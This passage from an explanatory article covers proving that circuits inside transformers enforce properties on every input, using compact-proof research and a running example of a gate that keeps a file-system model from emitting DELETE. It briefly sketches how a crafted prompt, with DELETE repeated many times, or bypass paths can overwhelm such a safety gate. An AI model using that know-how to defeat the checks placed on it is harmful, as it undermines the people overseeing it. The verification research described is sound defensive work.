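# Proving that a circuit built into a transformer enforces its property on every input

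## What has to be proved, and about which object

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word, a fragment of a word or a character) that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training normally sets. Engineers have also begun to set some weights directly, so that a specific part of the network does a specific job, such as adding two numbers or keeping a certain token out of the output. Tests on many prompts can show that such a part usually works, but showing that it works on every prompt requires a proof. Much of the difficulty is in stating what the theorem claims and which object it is about.

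### Transformers and circuits

The model first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, lists vocabularies of roughly 100,000 to 262,000 tokens for three current model families. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector starts the residual stream at its position. The network then works through a stack of blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write one block as two additions, where H holds the residual-stream vectors of all positions:

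H′ = H + Attn(H)

H″ = H′ + MLP(H′)

The attention step consists of several heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one, then copies over a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) passes each position's vector separately through a layer of simple nonlinear units, the neurons. After the last block, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size and takes its dot product with one fixed vector per vocabulary token to produce the output scores, or logits.

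Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of everything the heads and MLPs have written. In its course material on transformers, the Bau Lab credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing this view of the network, which the proofs below rely on heavily.

A circuit is a subset of these parts, with their connections, that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats the network as a graph G of components and the circuit as a subgraph C. Most circuits in the literature are discovered circuits, which training produced and researchers found afterwards. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces one such circuit in three models of three to four billion parameters. The circuit lets the model label a new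 sentence after a dozen examples labelled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar". In one of the models, it involves about twenty heads that store the class of each example, about ninety that read it back and two dozen that oppose the most recent label. No single reading or opposing head is necessary.

An engineered circuit starts from a design. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) explains that the compiler Tracr turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. Frontier language models can now write the weights of small networks from a description of the task. Sah compiles arithmetic into pretrained models by formula, without any training. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent add new heads and neurons to models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, almost always without changing an original weight. A designer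 can also start from an existing circuit. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies a circuit behind refusals in six language models, then scales its weights to make the models refuse harmful requests more reliably. The designer of a circuit knows what it is meant to compute, which helps a great deal in proving its property, but the rest of the model remains as opaque as before.

The following sections use the example of a model that writes commands for a file system and must not output the token DELETE unless the prompt contains an approval code. An engineer adds a gate in which one attention head checks for the code and, if it detects none, a neuron writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers DELETE's score by 10 points. The margin m(x) on prompt x is here the score of the highest-scoring permitted token minus the score of DELETE. The specification is that m(x) > 0 for every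 prompt x without the code.

This specification covers only models that always take the top-scoring token. Many models instead draw the next token at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score. A token two points behind its rival is then only about seven times less likely to be drawn, and will eventually appear. For such a model, the engineer needs either a much larger margin and an agreed failure rate, or a rule outside the network that removes the token.

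### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | In symbols | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[f(x)] ≥ b, for x drawn from a stated distribution | Showing that the true average is below b; one failure is not enough |
| Universal, over a finite declared domain D | m(x) > 0 for every x in D | A single x in D with m(x) ≤ 0 |
| Universal, over a continuous region | m(x, η) > 0 for every x in D and every shift η of size at most ε | A single pair of x and η with m(x, η) ≤ 0 |

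In the average claim, f is a score for the model's answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the expected value. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves claims of this form for small transformers, including 151 trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That task has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. A proof that accuracy is at least 99.9 percent would allow up to 16,777 wrong answers without identifying which inputs produce them. This is acceptable for a calculator that receives random inputs, but it is a poor fit for the gate because someone who wants DELETE can choose the prompt.

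A good test score is weaker still, since it only estimates average accuracy. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote ten addition circuits, and all ten correctly answered all 3,000 sealed test problems, on numbers of up to 30 digits. Yet each is known to be vulnerable to long runs of columns whose two digits sum to 9. A carry arriving from the right has to pass through every column in such a run, but the circuits use only a limited number of columns to the right when computing a carry. A run of five to eight columns, depending on the circuit, can break them. With random digits, one column in ten sums to 9, so a run of five starts at a given place about once in 100,000 times, and the test was unlikely to contain many. Anyone who knows the design can easily write a problem that contains one. Rivadeneira Quintero therefore calls the circuits exact on the test and "not proven exact on every input".

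A counterexample is a specific input in the declared domain on which the property fails. One is enough to refute a universal claim, and anyone can check it by running the model. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove the claim, however long it ran, unless it covered the whole domain.

A finite domain can in principle be checked input by input, but the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁰ four-token prompts. A proof must therefore either cover many inputs with one argument or apply only to a small, declared domain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) takes the second approach, using a domain of 1,280 listed prompts for a circuit that closes quotation marks.

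Claims about continuous regions arise because the network computes with vectors, and a region of vectors has infinitely many points. Somani, for example, asks whether a decision survives every small shift of the final residual-stream vector. Ladner and Althoff use a region that contains the vectors of all synonyms of a word and all the points between them, so one region covers an enormous number of paraphrases. Most points in such a region correspond to no text at all. A proof over the region still covers every real sentence inside it, but a counterexample may be a point that no user could type.

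### Four objects of proof

"The gate works" can be a statement about four different things.

A theorem can be about the circuit alone, with everything else in the network deleted. Deletion can mean setting the missing contributions to zero, as Somani does, or replacing them with an average over some set of prompts, as others do. Hadad and colleagues note that critics call zero arbitrary, because such values may never have occurred in training. The choice can decide the result. Gao and Gao kept only their named heads at the last position of the prompt and replaced the output of all others. With replacement values averaged over ordinary text, the circuit kept none of the margin and did no better than a random set of heads. With values from closely matched prompts, it kept about 60 percent. A later, larger set of 189 heads produced a bigger margin alone than the complete model did, because the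 deleted heads had on balance reduced it. A theorem about the isolated circuit can therefore understate or overstate the full model's performance.

A proof can be about the circuit inside the running model. The gate's head reads a residual stream that other heads have already written to, so the proof has to cover every stream that the earlier layers can produce. Rivadeneira Quintero's gates are exactly zero away from their trigger by construction, but this doesn't settle which prompts count as away from the trigger. On about a million tokens of encyclopedia text, the best-behaved circuits changed nothing, but wording close to the task's template can open a gate unintentionally.

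The user of the file system depends on the whole model, but a theorem that the gate always subtracts its 10 points covers only the circuit in place. It doesn't establish whether subtracting 10 points is enough to enforce the property.

Last, the proof may concern a simplified stand-in, such as a short program that describes the circuit or a sparse network trained to imitate a layer in more readable form. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty most active features of such a network for GPT-2 before and after. At the worst layer, the overlap (shared features divided by all features in either list) was 0.27. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21 percent of these paraphrases. Even so, a rule proved about the stand-in carries over to the original only if a second proof bounds the difference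 between them.

Carrying a result from one object to another requires a bound on how much their outputs differ, and such bridging proofs have a standard form. Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to show that the outputs of the isolated circuit and the whole network differ by at most δ throughout a region. If every score is off by at most δ, the margin between two scores is off by at most 2δ. So if the isolated circuit keeps DELETE's score behind by more than 2δ everywhere in the region, the whole model keeps it behind too.

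### The margin inequality

Because the final residual-stream vector is a sum, its effect on the margin splits into parts. Gao and Gao write this out for their models: the margin between two tokens equals the sum of what every head, every MLP and the original token vector contribute, divided by the size of the final vector. That size is a positive number, so it cannot change which token is ahead. For the gate, collect the gate's own contribution in c(x) and everybody else's in r(x). The property then holds exactly when

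c(x) + r(x) > 0 for every x in D.

The proof must show both that c(x) is large and that r(x) can't fall low enough to cancel it. Suppose the gate provably contributes 10 points whenever the code is missing. On ordinary prompts the rest of the model might favour DELETE by 3 points, so r(x) is −3 and the margin is 7. Now someone submits a prompt that repeats DELETE forty times, and heads that copy repeated words push r(x) down to −12. The margin is now −2, so the model outputs DELETE even though the gate still contributes its 10 points.

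Negative values of r(x) are common in real models. In one of Gao and Gao's models, the average margin was 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66, the nine layers before those contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. Switching off the two dozen opposing heads raised the margin by 1.39. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that this kind of opposition is already present in the untouched model, whereas earlier work had mostly looked for compensation after removing a part.

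The term r(x) also includes every bypass, meaning every route to an output that does not pass through the circuit. Somani switched off the two heads selected for closing quotation marks, and the model still got 1,256 of its 1,280 prompts right. An engineer who removes one component at a time and watches the output could miss such routes. GPT-2 Small, for example, has three heads that copy a name to the output and eight known backups for them. In the experiments of *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the backups ranked near the bottom of all heads in importance while the three main heads were running, and near the top once those three were removed.

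The sum is exact for a single run, but c and r are not independent, because later layers are nonlinear and read what the gate has written. Changing the gate also changes r(x), so deleting the gate and measuring what is left does not give r(x). The final rescaling alone causes sizeable errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared each head's share in the sum with the direct effect of removing its output from the final vector in GPT-2 Small, and the two differed by 49 percent of the effect's size on average. The difference was zero after the model was retrained to work without this rescaling. A proof has to bound r(x) with the gate switched on, including whatever the later layers do in response to it.

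### Bounds and solvers

In practice no one can compute the minimum of r(x) over a large domain, so proofs use bounds. A sound lower bound is guaranteed never to be above the true minimum. If a prover shows that r(x) is at least −8 on every input, the true minimum may be −5, but it cannot be −9. Together with c(x) ≥ 10, this bound proves the property, because the margin is then at least 2. Attacks give an upper bound on the same minimum. An attacker who finds a prompt with r(x) = −5 has shown that the minimum is −5 or lower, so it lies between −8 and −5. Ladner and Althoff report their results as such pairs, with one value from attacks and one from a verifier.

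A sound bound is easy to prove if it may be loose. "Accuracy is at least 0 percent" is true of every model, and Gross and colleagues use this null proof as one extreme of their scale. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning sound but too weak to be useful. For the gate, a proof that r(x) ≥ −500 is vacuous in effect, because 10 − 500 is far below zero. The gate may still work, since the real minimum of r could be −5 and the prover has not shown it. Bounding c and r separately can also loosen the bound, because the gate may be weakest on one prompt while the rest of the model pushes hardest against it on another.

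An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. To check the gate, the engineer enters the weights as constants and the prompt as unknowns, then adds the negation of the desired property, which is that the prompt has no approval code and DELETE still ranks first. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds on the whole domain. The solver may also run out of time, which leaves the question open. Attention makes this likely because it multiplies unknowns by one another, and solvers handle sums and simple case distinctions far better. Ladner and Althoff write that current verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

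The solver's result also applies to the network as a mathematical formula, rather than as a program running on particular hardware. Somani's proofs use exact fractions, while a graphics processor rounds at every step. This difference can change the output. Five of Rivadeneira Quintero's multiplication circuits solved a 20-digit problem on the hardware used for evaluation, but on a laptop's graphics processor three of the five gave the same wrong answer as the unmodified model.

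## Proofs derived from a full explanation of a small transformer

The margin inequality is easiest to handle when the prover has explained every part of the network. Gross and colleagues chose a transformer small enough that they could explain every matrix in it. They then turned that explanation into compact proofs, which are much shorter than a run of the model on every input.

### A transformer that picks the largest number

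The model takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and no final rescaling. Its residual stream is 32 numbers wide, and it has about 8,300 weights in total. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. Training each copy took under an hour on an ordinary processor. The copies' average accuracy on all possible inputs is 0.9992.

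Because there is only one layer, no later component reads what the head writes. Apart from small effects of position, the output scores split exactly into two terms:

scores = Σᵢ αᵢ · w(tᵢ) + d(t_last)

Here tᵢ is the number at position i and αᵢ is the share of attention it receives. The vector w(tᵢ) holds the 64 score changes that the head would write if it attended only to that number. The last term is a bypass, a path from the last number to the output that skips the head. The shares αᵢ come from the softmax function, which exponentiates the attention scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the shares add up to 1. Anyone can compute complete tables of the attention scores, w and d from the weights, without running the model on any sequence.

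The attention score hardly depends on the last number and rises by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to. After exponentiation, a number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. On the input 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 gets roughly twelve times as much attention as the 38, and the other two get practically none. Singular value decomposition splits the table of scores into a sum of simple patterns and measures the strength of each. The first pattern is about 620 times as strong as the second, so it accounts for nearly the whole table.

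The table for w shows that the head copies the number it attends to. Attending to 40, for example, raises the score of the answer 40 above that of every other answer. The copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but those matter only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01 percent of sequences. The direct path and the effects of position are minor. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

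### An argument and a computation

Up to this point the work is ordinary reverse engineering, backed by measurements. To get a theorem, Gross and colleagues write a program C that takes any set of weights for this architecture and returns a number. They also prove, once and for all, that the number never exceeds the true accuracy:

C(M′) ≤ accuracy(M′) for every model M′

Running C on the trained weights then gives the bound. The proof consists of the general argument and the record of that run. Since the argument is short compared with the run, proof length is measured by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

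The inequality holds for any weights, even those that do something quite different from attending and copying. The explanation guided the design of C, but the theorem does not assume that the explanation is correct. If it is wrong, C returns a low number that is still a valid bound.

For the proof to be sound, C must use the values that would hurt accuracy most for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Setting those parts to zero or to an average value, as experimenters do, would not give a guarantee.

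These proofs also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for rounding on real hardware. Gross and colleagues state the two additional error bounds that would account for it, but leave proving them to future work.

The simplest choice of C runs the model on all 16,777,216 sequences and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy without an explanation of how the model works. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, and each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64.

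### The cubic proof

A shorter proof has to cover many sequences with one check. That check could soundly assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful number in the sequence, because the head's output is a weighted average and cannot be more extreme than its most extreme member. But the resulting accuracy bound is 0, which is useless, because a model that ignores the largest number gets the answer wrong.

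The assumption is too harsh because the model cannot distribute its attention freely. Softmax fixes the shares once the numbers are given. Take the largest number, the last number and one particular wrong answer as fixed. The head's push towards the wrong answer is then

s = Σᵢ vᵢ e^(aᵢ) / Σᵢ e^(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is the attention score at position i and vᵢ is how much attending there favours the wrong answer over the right one. Now suppose that two of the other positions hold different numbers, x and y. One can overwrite the y with a second x, or the x with a second y. Gross and colleagues show by direct calculation that these two changes never move s in the same direction. The mixed sequence therefore lies between the two purer ones, and one of them is at least as bad for the model.

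Repeating the step leads to a sequence in which all the free positions hold the same number. Such a pure sequence has at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every pure sequence that can be built this way from a given sequence, it is also right on the given sequence. A similar argument shows that, in the worst arrangements, equal numbers sit together when the positions are ranked by the attention they attract, so C needs to try only two arrangements.

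C can certify many sequences with few checks. For example, there are 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences whose largest number is 50, whose last number is 20 and whose other three positions hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. C checks only the 50 cases in which the two smaller numbers are equal. If 48 of them pass, the model is correct on every sequence whose two smaller numbers are both among those 48, even when the two differ. The 50 checks therefore certify 3 × 48² = 6,912 sequences. C counts the remaining 588 as errors, although the model may answer most of them correctly.

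This comes to about 179,000 cases over all combinations, instead of 16.8 million sequences. Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. Its average bound is 0.9531.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the counting rule, and some from simplifications inside each check. For example, C adds the worst positional effect separately. It also lets the direct path and each attended number favour a different wrong answer at once, which cannot happen in a real run.

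### Below cubic, and what each trick is worth

To reduce the computation further, C can no longer check every combination of largest, last and third number. The learned mechanism suggests where to save computation. In the copy that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, attending to a smaller number can raise a wrong answer's score by about 43 points, while attending to the largest number usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. When the smaller number is one below the largest, its reduced share of attention limits the increase to about 13 points, which can still overturn that lead. The increase falls to about 1 point when the number is three below the largest, and to 0.3 when it is four below.

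So C can group all numbers that are at least a certain gap below the largest and assume the worst case for them, and it loses little by doing so. C does not cover sequences in which a smaller number falls inside the gap, which make up about 6.9 percent of the total. Finding good gaps may take a long search, but this is not part of the proof. C needs only the finished table of gaps and a check that each one works.

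C must also bound separately some quantities that depend on a shared variable, and this is where the mean+diff trick comes in. Suppose one part of the network contributes +5 or −5 depending on the largest number, and a second part contributes the opposite. Their sum is always 0, but the two separate minima add up to −10. The trick moves the average of the second part over to the first before taking minima:

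min (f + g) ≥ min (f + mean of g) + min (g − mean of g)

The mean is taken over the variable that f does not share. In the example, both terms on the right are 0 and the bound is exact. The inequality always holds, and it is tight when g varies little around its mean. The explanation of the model predicts such low variation for several components.

Two further savings use low-rank approximation. C keeps the one or two strongest patterns of a matrix, computes with them exactly and bounds the rest as an error. For attention scores only differences matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax shares unchanged. The "max row-diff" trick therefore bounds the largest difference within a row of a matrix product AB, without multiplying A and B:

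largest difference in row r of AB ≤ Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest difference in row k of B)

Gross and colleagues combined ten ways of bounding the error in the attention scores with five for the direct path, and used each combination with and without mean+diff, for 100 subcubic strategies. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The table gives averages over the 151 copies, with each bound converted into the number of inputs it leaves uncertified.

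| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Inputs not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 13,400 (all real errors) |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 787,000 |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Subcubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 10.9 million |
| Low-rank attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 5.5 million |
| The same without max row-diff | 2²² | 0.284 | 12.0 million |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 6.2 million |
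| The same without max row-diff | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 | all but about 57 |
| Both low-rank | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 6.5 million |
| Both, with the cheapest error bounds | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 12.0 million |

Leaving out mean+diff halves the subcubic bound but barely changes the operation count. Leaving out max row-diff for the direct path makes the bound vacuous. The direct path contributes almost nothing to the model's behaviour, but the proof still needs a tighter bound on it than the crude one.

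The low-rank versions save no operations at this size, only as the vocabulary and the model grow. Moving from a cubic to a subcubic proof makes it sixteen times shorter but loses the guarantee for a quarter of all inputs. That is a poor trade when the computation takes seconds either way, but Gross and colleagues made it to learn how length and tightness are related. They never found a way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices.

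### From an accuracy bound to a claim about every input

An accuracy of 0.9992 over 16,777,216 inputs means about 13,400 wrong answers, so "correct on every input" is false for the average copy, and no method can prove it. The standard deviation of accuracy across copies is 0.0015, which is larger than the average distance from 1, so some copies may make no errors. For such a copy, the brute-force run proves the universal claim. The cubic proof is very unlikely to do so, because a bound of 1 would be more than five standard deviations above its average bound.

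The cubic proof leaves 787,000 inputs uncertified. The model answers fewer than 2 percent of them incorrectly, but they include all of its errors. Running the model on just these inputs would therefore produce a complete list of its errors, or prove that it makes none, with about 5 percent of the computation that brute force requires.

That remedy is impractical for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more models in four further settings, with sequences of up to twenty numbers. For twenty numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, about 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof finishes in under two minutes, with an average bound of 88.4 percent. The best subcubic bound in that setting is 56.1 percent. This is the study's strongest argument for compact proofs, because brute force is infeasible at that length. Yet the uncertified 11.6 percent of the 64²⁰ possible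 sequences amount to more than 10³⁵, too many to ever check by running the model.

The proof of the accuracy bound also establishes universal claims, which the single percentage does not show. In the worked example, it shows that the model is right on all 6,912 sequences in a precisely described family. Together, the certified families form a domain on which the model provably never fails. Gross and colleagues point out that the same partition yields a bound for any distribution of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary, but that bound is 0 if the adversary uses only uncertified families. An engineer could rely on such a proof against a hostile user only if something outside the model rejected every input outside the certified domain.

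### Multiplying permutations

Attention-only models leave out the MLPs, which do much of a language model's computation. Two follow-up studies examined models with a nonlinear layer. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and applying one after another gives another permutation. Each network receives two permutations, x and y, and is trained to output the result, x⋆y, so it has 14,400 possible inputs.

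These networks are not transformers. They have one hidden layer of neurons and no attention, which makes them resemble the MLP of a transformer taken on its own. The score of a candidate answer z is

score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Each neuron adds a weight for x to a weight for y and, if the sum is positive, raises or lowers each candidate in proportion to its output weights.

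In one of two earlier explanations of how such networks work, Stander and colleagues (2024) observed that a neuron's weights are almost constant on large blocks of permutations called cosets. An example is the set of all 24 permutations that send a given object to a given place. The neuron's two weights cancel when the correct answer lies in its block. Otherwise, the neuron is active and favours candidates outside the block.

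The observation is accurate but incomplete. It does not specify how strongly the neuron responds when the answer lies outside the block, or anything about the neuron's output weights except that they are smaller inside the block. It also omits the bias b(z). A proof has to assume the worst case for each of these. When Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a verifier, the accuracy bound was 0 percent for all 100 networks, even though every network is perfectly accurate.

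Their own, more specific explanation uses five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Every permutation of five objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges those points. In the basic form of the circuit, each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of points, and formulas determine all its weights from that pair and one direction shared by all 25 pairs. The total contribution of all the pairs to candidate z depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹, which measures how z differs from the correct answer. A trained network contains several such circuits, some built on larger sets of points.

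This symmetry makes a short proof possible. The verifier takes the network and a description that assigns each neuron to its place in a circuit, then works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network in which the formulas hold exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin. By symmetry the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs, so a single run is enough.
3. For each input, it bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
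4. It certifies every input for which the margin exceeds that difference.

Steps 3 and 4 are a bridging proof, as described earlier. The bound stays sound even if the description is false, because the idealised network is then far from the real one and step 4 certifies little.

Wu and colleagues got bounds of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks. Roughly half the networks had bounds near 100 percent and most of the rest had bounds of 0, for an average of 50.4 percent. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. This speedup has no practical value for such a short computation, but the gap widens for larger groups because the verifier's running time grows with the square of the group's size, while that of brute force grows with the cube.

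For one network shown in detail, the bound is exactly 100 percent. Rounding errors aside, this proves that the network combines every pair of permutations correctly. The proof for the largest-number model never reached 100 percent because the two models' margins differ. The idealised permutation network has the same margin on every input, so there are no hard cases where a small error could flip the answer. In the largest-number model, two numbers that differ by 1 compete closely for attention, and the margin shrinks on these inputs, where the proof needs the tightest bounds.

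### Addition as the area under a curve

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer, with four heads and an MLP of 512 neurons, that adds two numbers modulo 59. Sums wrap around after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. They fixed all attention weights at one half, so attention does not vary with the input and the MLP does the nonlinear part of the computation. They trained 151 models, long enough that the one they studied in detail answers all 3,481 input pairs correctly.

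Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into this MLP and what comes out. The model places each number a at an angle ka on a circle, for each of a few frequencies k. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point at the halfway angle, k(a + b)/2. The MLP doubles that angle to k(a + b), and the output layer gives each candidate c a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. But these researchers had established the doubling step only by running the MLP on every input, so a proof based on their account would be no shorter than brute force for that step.

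The explanation that Yip and colleagues found rests on a regularity in the weights. Each neuron has a phase φ, which says at what angle it responds most strongly. Its effect on the output has a phase too, and that phase is almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the neurons for one frequency are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up such neurons is the schoolbook method of estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles, one per neuron, and the exact area is known:

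∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and its value is the score the model needs.

Bounding the MLP's error then requires bounding how far the curve departs from the rectangles. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to summarise exactly, and an absolute-value half. For the absolute-value half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within each rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these differences takes one pass over the neurons. A second sum covers the small deviations from the rule that output phases are double the input phases. The resulting bound holds for every a, b and c, and computing it does not require running the MLP on any input.

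The model examined most closely uses four frequencies. The proved bounds on the error, relative to the average size of the integral, are 0.70, 0.49, 0.54 and 0.48. The measured errors are 0.05, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03, so the bounds are ten to sixteen times too large. Yip and colleagues explain that the errors partly cancel where the rectangles are dense on one stretch of the curve and sparse on the next, and that they found no way to account for this cancellation that takes little computation.

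They also tested the method on the other models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Those 100 models use 358 frequencies in total, and the measured errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of these. The median bound in that group was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a bound that does not use the explanation.

An error bound of this size is still far from a proof that the model adds correctly. At frequency 12, for example, a candidate five above the correct sum gets cos(2π/59), or 99.4 percent, of the correct score, because 12 × 5 = 60 is almost exactly one full turn. The model distinguishes the two by combining several frequencies. A proof of correctness would also have to combine them, with error bounds small enough to preserve the difference between the scores. Yip and colleagues bound only the error of the MLP.

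When a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, the averaged point is close to the centre, which leaves almost no signal at that frequency. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and that this second response favours the correct answer in just those cases. Dismissing the weaker frequencies as noise would therefore miss part of what keeps the model accurate on its hardest inputs.

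### Proof tightness as a grade for explanations

All three groups were at least as interested in testing explanations as in guaranteeing behaviour. People who reverse-engineer networks have few strict tests of whether they have succeeded, and two teams can publish different accounts of the same network, as they did for the permutation task. A compact proof provides a numerical score for an explanation. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than brute force and gives a bound close to the network's true accuracy.

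Results from the largest-number models give this idea some support. Several subcubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern plus an error. The better that description fits one of the 151 copies, the tighter the bound tends to be for a proof of the same length. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explains about 41 percent of the variation in the bound. The comparison has to hold length fixed. Across all 102 strategies, the relation reverses because the proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and shorter proofs give looser bounds.

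Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation of the permutation networks with interventions, altering parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the coset explanation cannot be right, and the results again seemed to support it. In this case, the interventions did not distinguish a true explanation from a false one, whereas the proofs clearly distinguished the two accounts.

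The failed proofs also revealed differences between the networks. All 100 show the regularities that the two earlier explanations describe, so an observer who looked only for those would have concluded that they all work alike. Wu and colleagues looked again because some of the bounds were zero. In many of the failing networks, they found that the direction that should be common to all pairs of points varied from pair to pair, or that some pairs had no neuron. The average bound among the 55 networks with neither defect was 91.7 percent.

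A high score is more trustworthy than a low one. A tight bound is proven, and it is hard to see how a badly mistaken explanation could lead to one in much less time than brute force. A vacuous bound may mean that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, or only that the proof was poorly constructed. The mean+diff trick, for example, doubled a bound without changing the model or the explanation. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset verifier may have been stricter than necessary, and they do not count its zeros as strong evidence against the coset account.

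### Applying the method to an engineered circuit

In all of these studies, training produced the circuit and people explained it afterwards. The designer of the DELETE gate starts with the explanation, which was the slowest part to obtain in these studies. Part of the mathematics also applies to the gate. Gross and colleagues note that their convexity theorems apply to retrieval tasks in general, and finding an approval code is a retrieval task. If the gate sat in the first layer, every token would have a fixed attention score and effect on the gate. The head's worst prompt without a code would then be one token repeated in every free position (a pure sequence), and the engineer could check those cases one by one. The argument doesn't apply in a later layer, because the same token's score and effect can vary from prompt to prompt.

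The bypass is a bigger obstacle. In the largest-number model, it is a table with only 64 rows, one for each possible last number, yet a crude bound on it reduced the certified inputs to 57. In a language model, the corresponding term covers everything that the original network computes. Even though the largest-number model had only one task, the subcubic proofs left about 30 percent or more of its inputs uncertified on average.

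The tasks were also unusually easy to specify. A one-line program can compute the largest of four numbers, and short programs can compute the product of two permutations and a sum modulo 59, so it is always clear what counts as an error. The rule about DELETE is equally exact if the engineer can define what counts as an approval code. For a less exact rule, such as one against helping with harmful requests, a proof could at most show that the model agrees with someone's formal definition of "harmful".

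## Why proofs grow with the computation nobody has explained

In the largest-number model, the direct path from the last number to the output barely affects the answers, yet a crude bound on that path made the guarantee worthless. The same difficulty arises wherever part of a network remains unexplained. To stay sound, a prover must either compute what that part does in every case, which lengthens the proof, or assume the worst possible effect, which loosens the bound.

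Gross and colleagues faced this choice at the direct path. For each of the 64 possible answers, their checking program has to add the head's contribution, which depends mainly on the largest number, to the direct path's, which depends on the last number. Checking every combination takes 64³, or 262,144, additions. The program can instead find the most that any last number could add to each answer's score and use that maximum for every input. This takes only about 8,000 steps, but the bound then overstates the direct path's contribution whenever the actual last number adds less than the maximum.

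A prover who understands nothing about the model can still prove a tighter bound on its accuracy by checking more inputs, and the bound improves in proportion to the proof's length. Jason Gross described this baseline to Daniel Filan in 2025, in episode 40 of the podcast *AXRP*. If the model is run on half of the inputs and is correct on all of them, its accuracy is at least 50 percent. This method cannot give a shorter proof of a universal claim such as the gate's, because checking only part of the domain does not prove it.

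Understanding the model slows the proof's growth because one regularity can cover many inputs at once. Gross told Filan that to get from brute force to the cubic proof, a prover needs to know only that the model finds its answer by attending to a single number, and can count everything else as error.

### Pessimal ablation

For the DELETE gate, suppose that r(x), the contribution of the rest of the model, is the sum of an explained part e(x) and an unexplained part u(x). Experimenters and provers replace u(x) with different values:

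| Method | What replaces u(x) | Resulting margin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | c(x) + e(x) |
| Mean ablation | Its average over some set of prompts | c(x) + e(x) + average of u |
| Pessimal ablation | The lowest value that the prover cannot rule out | c(x) + e(x) + lowest possible u |

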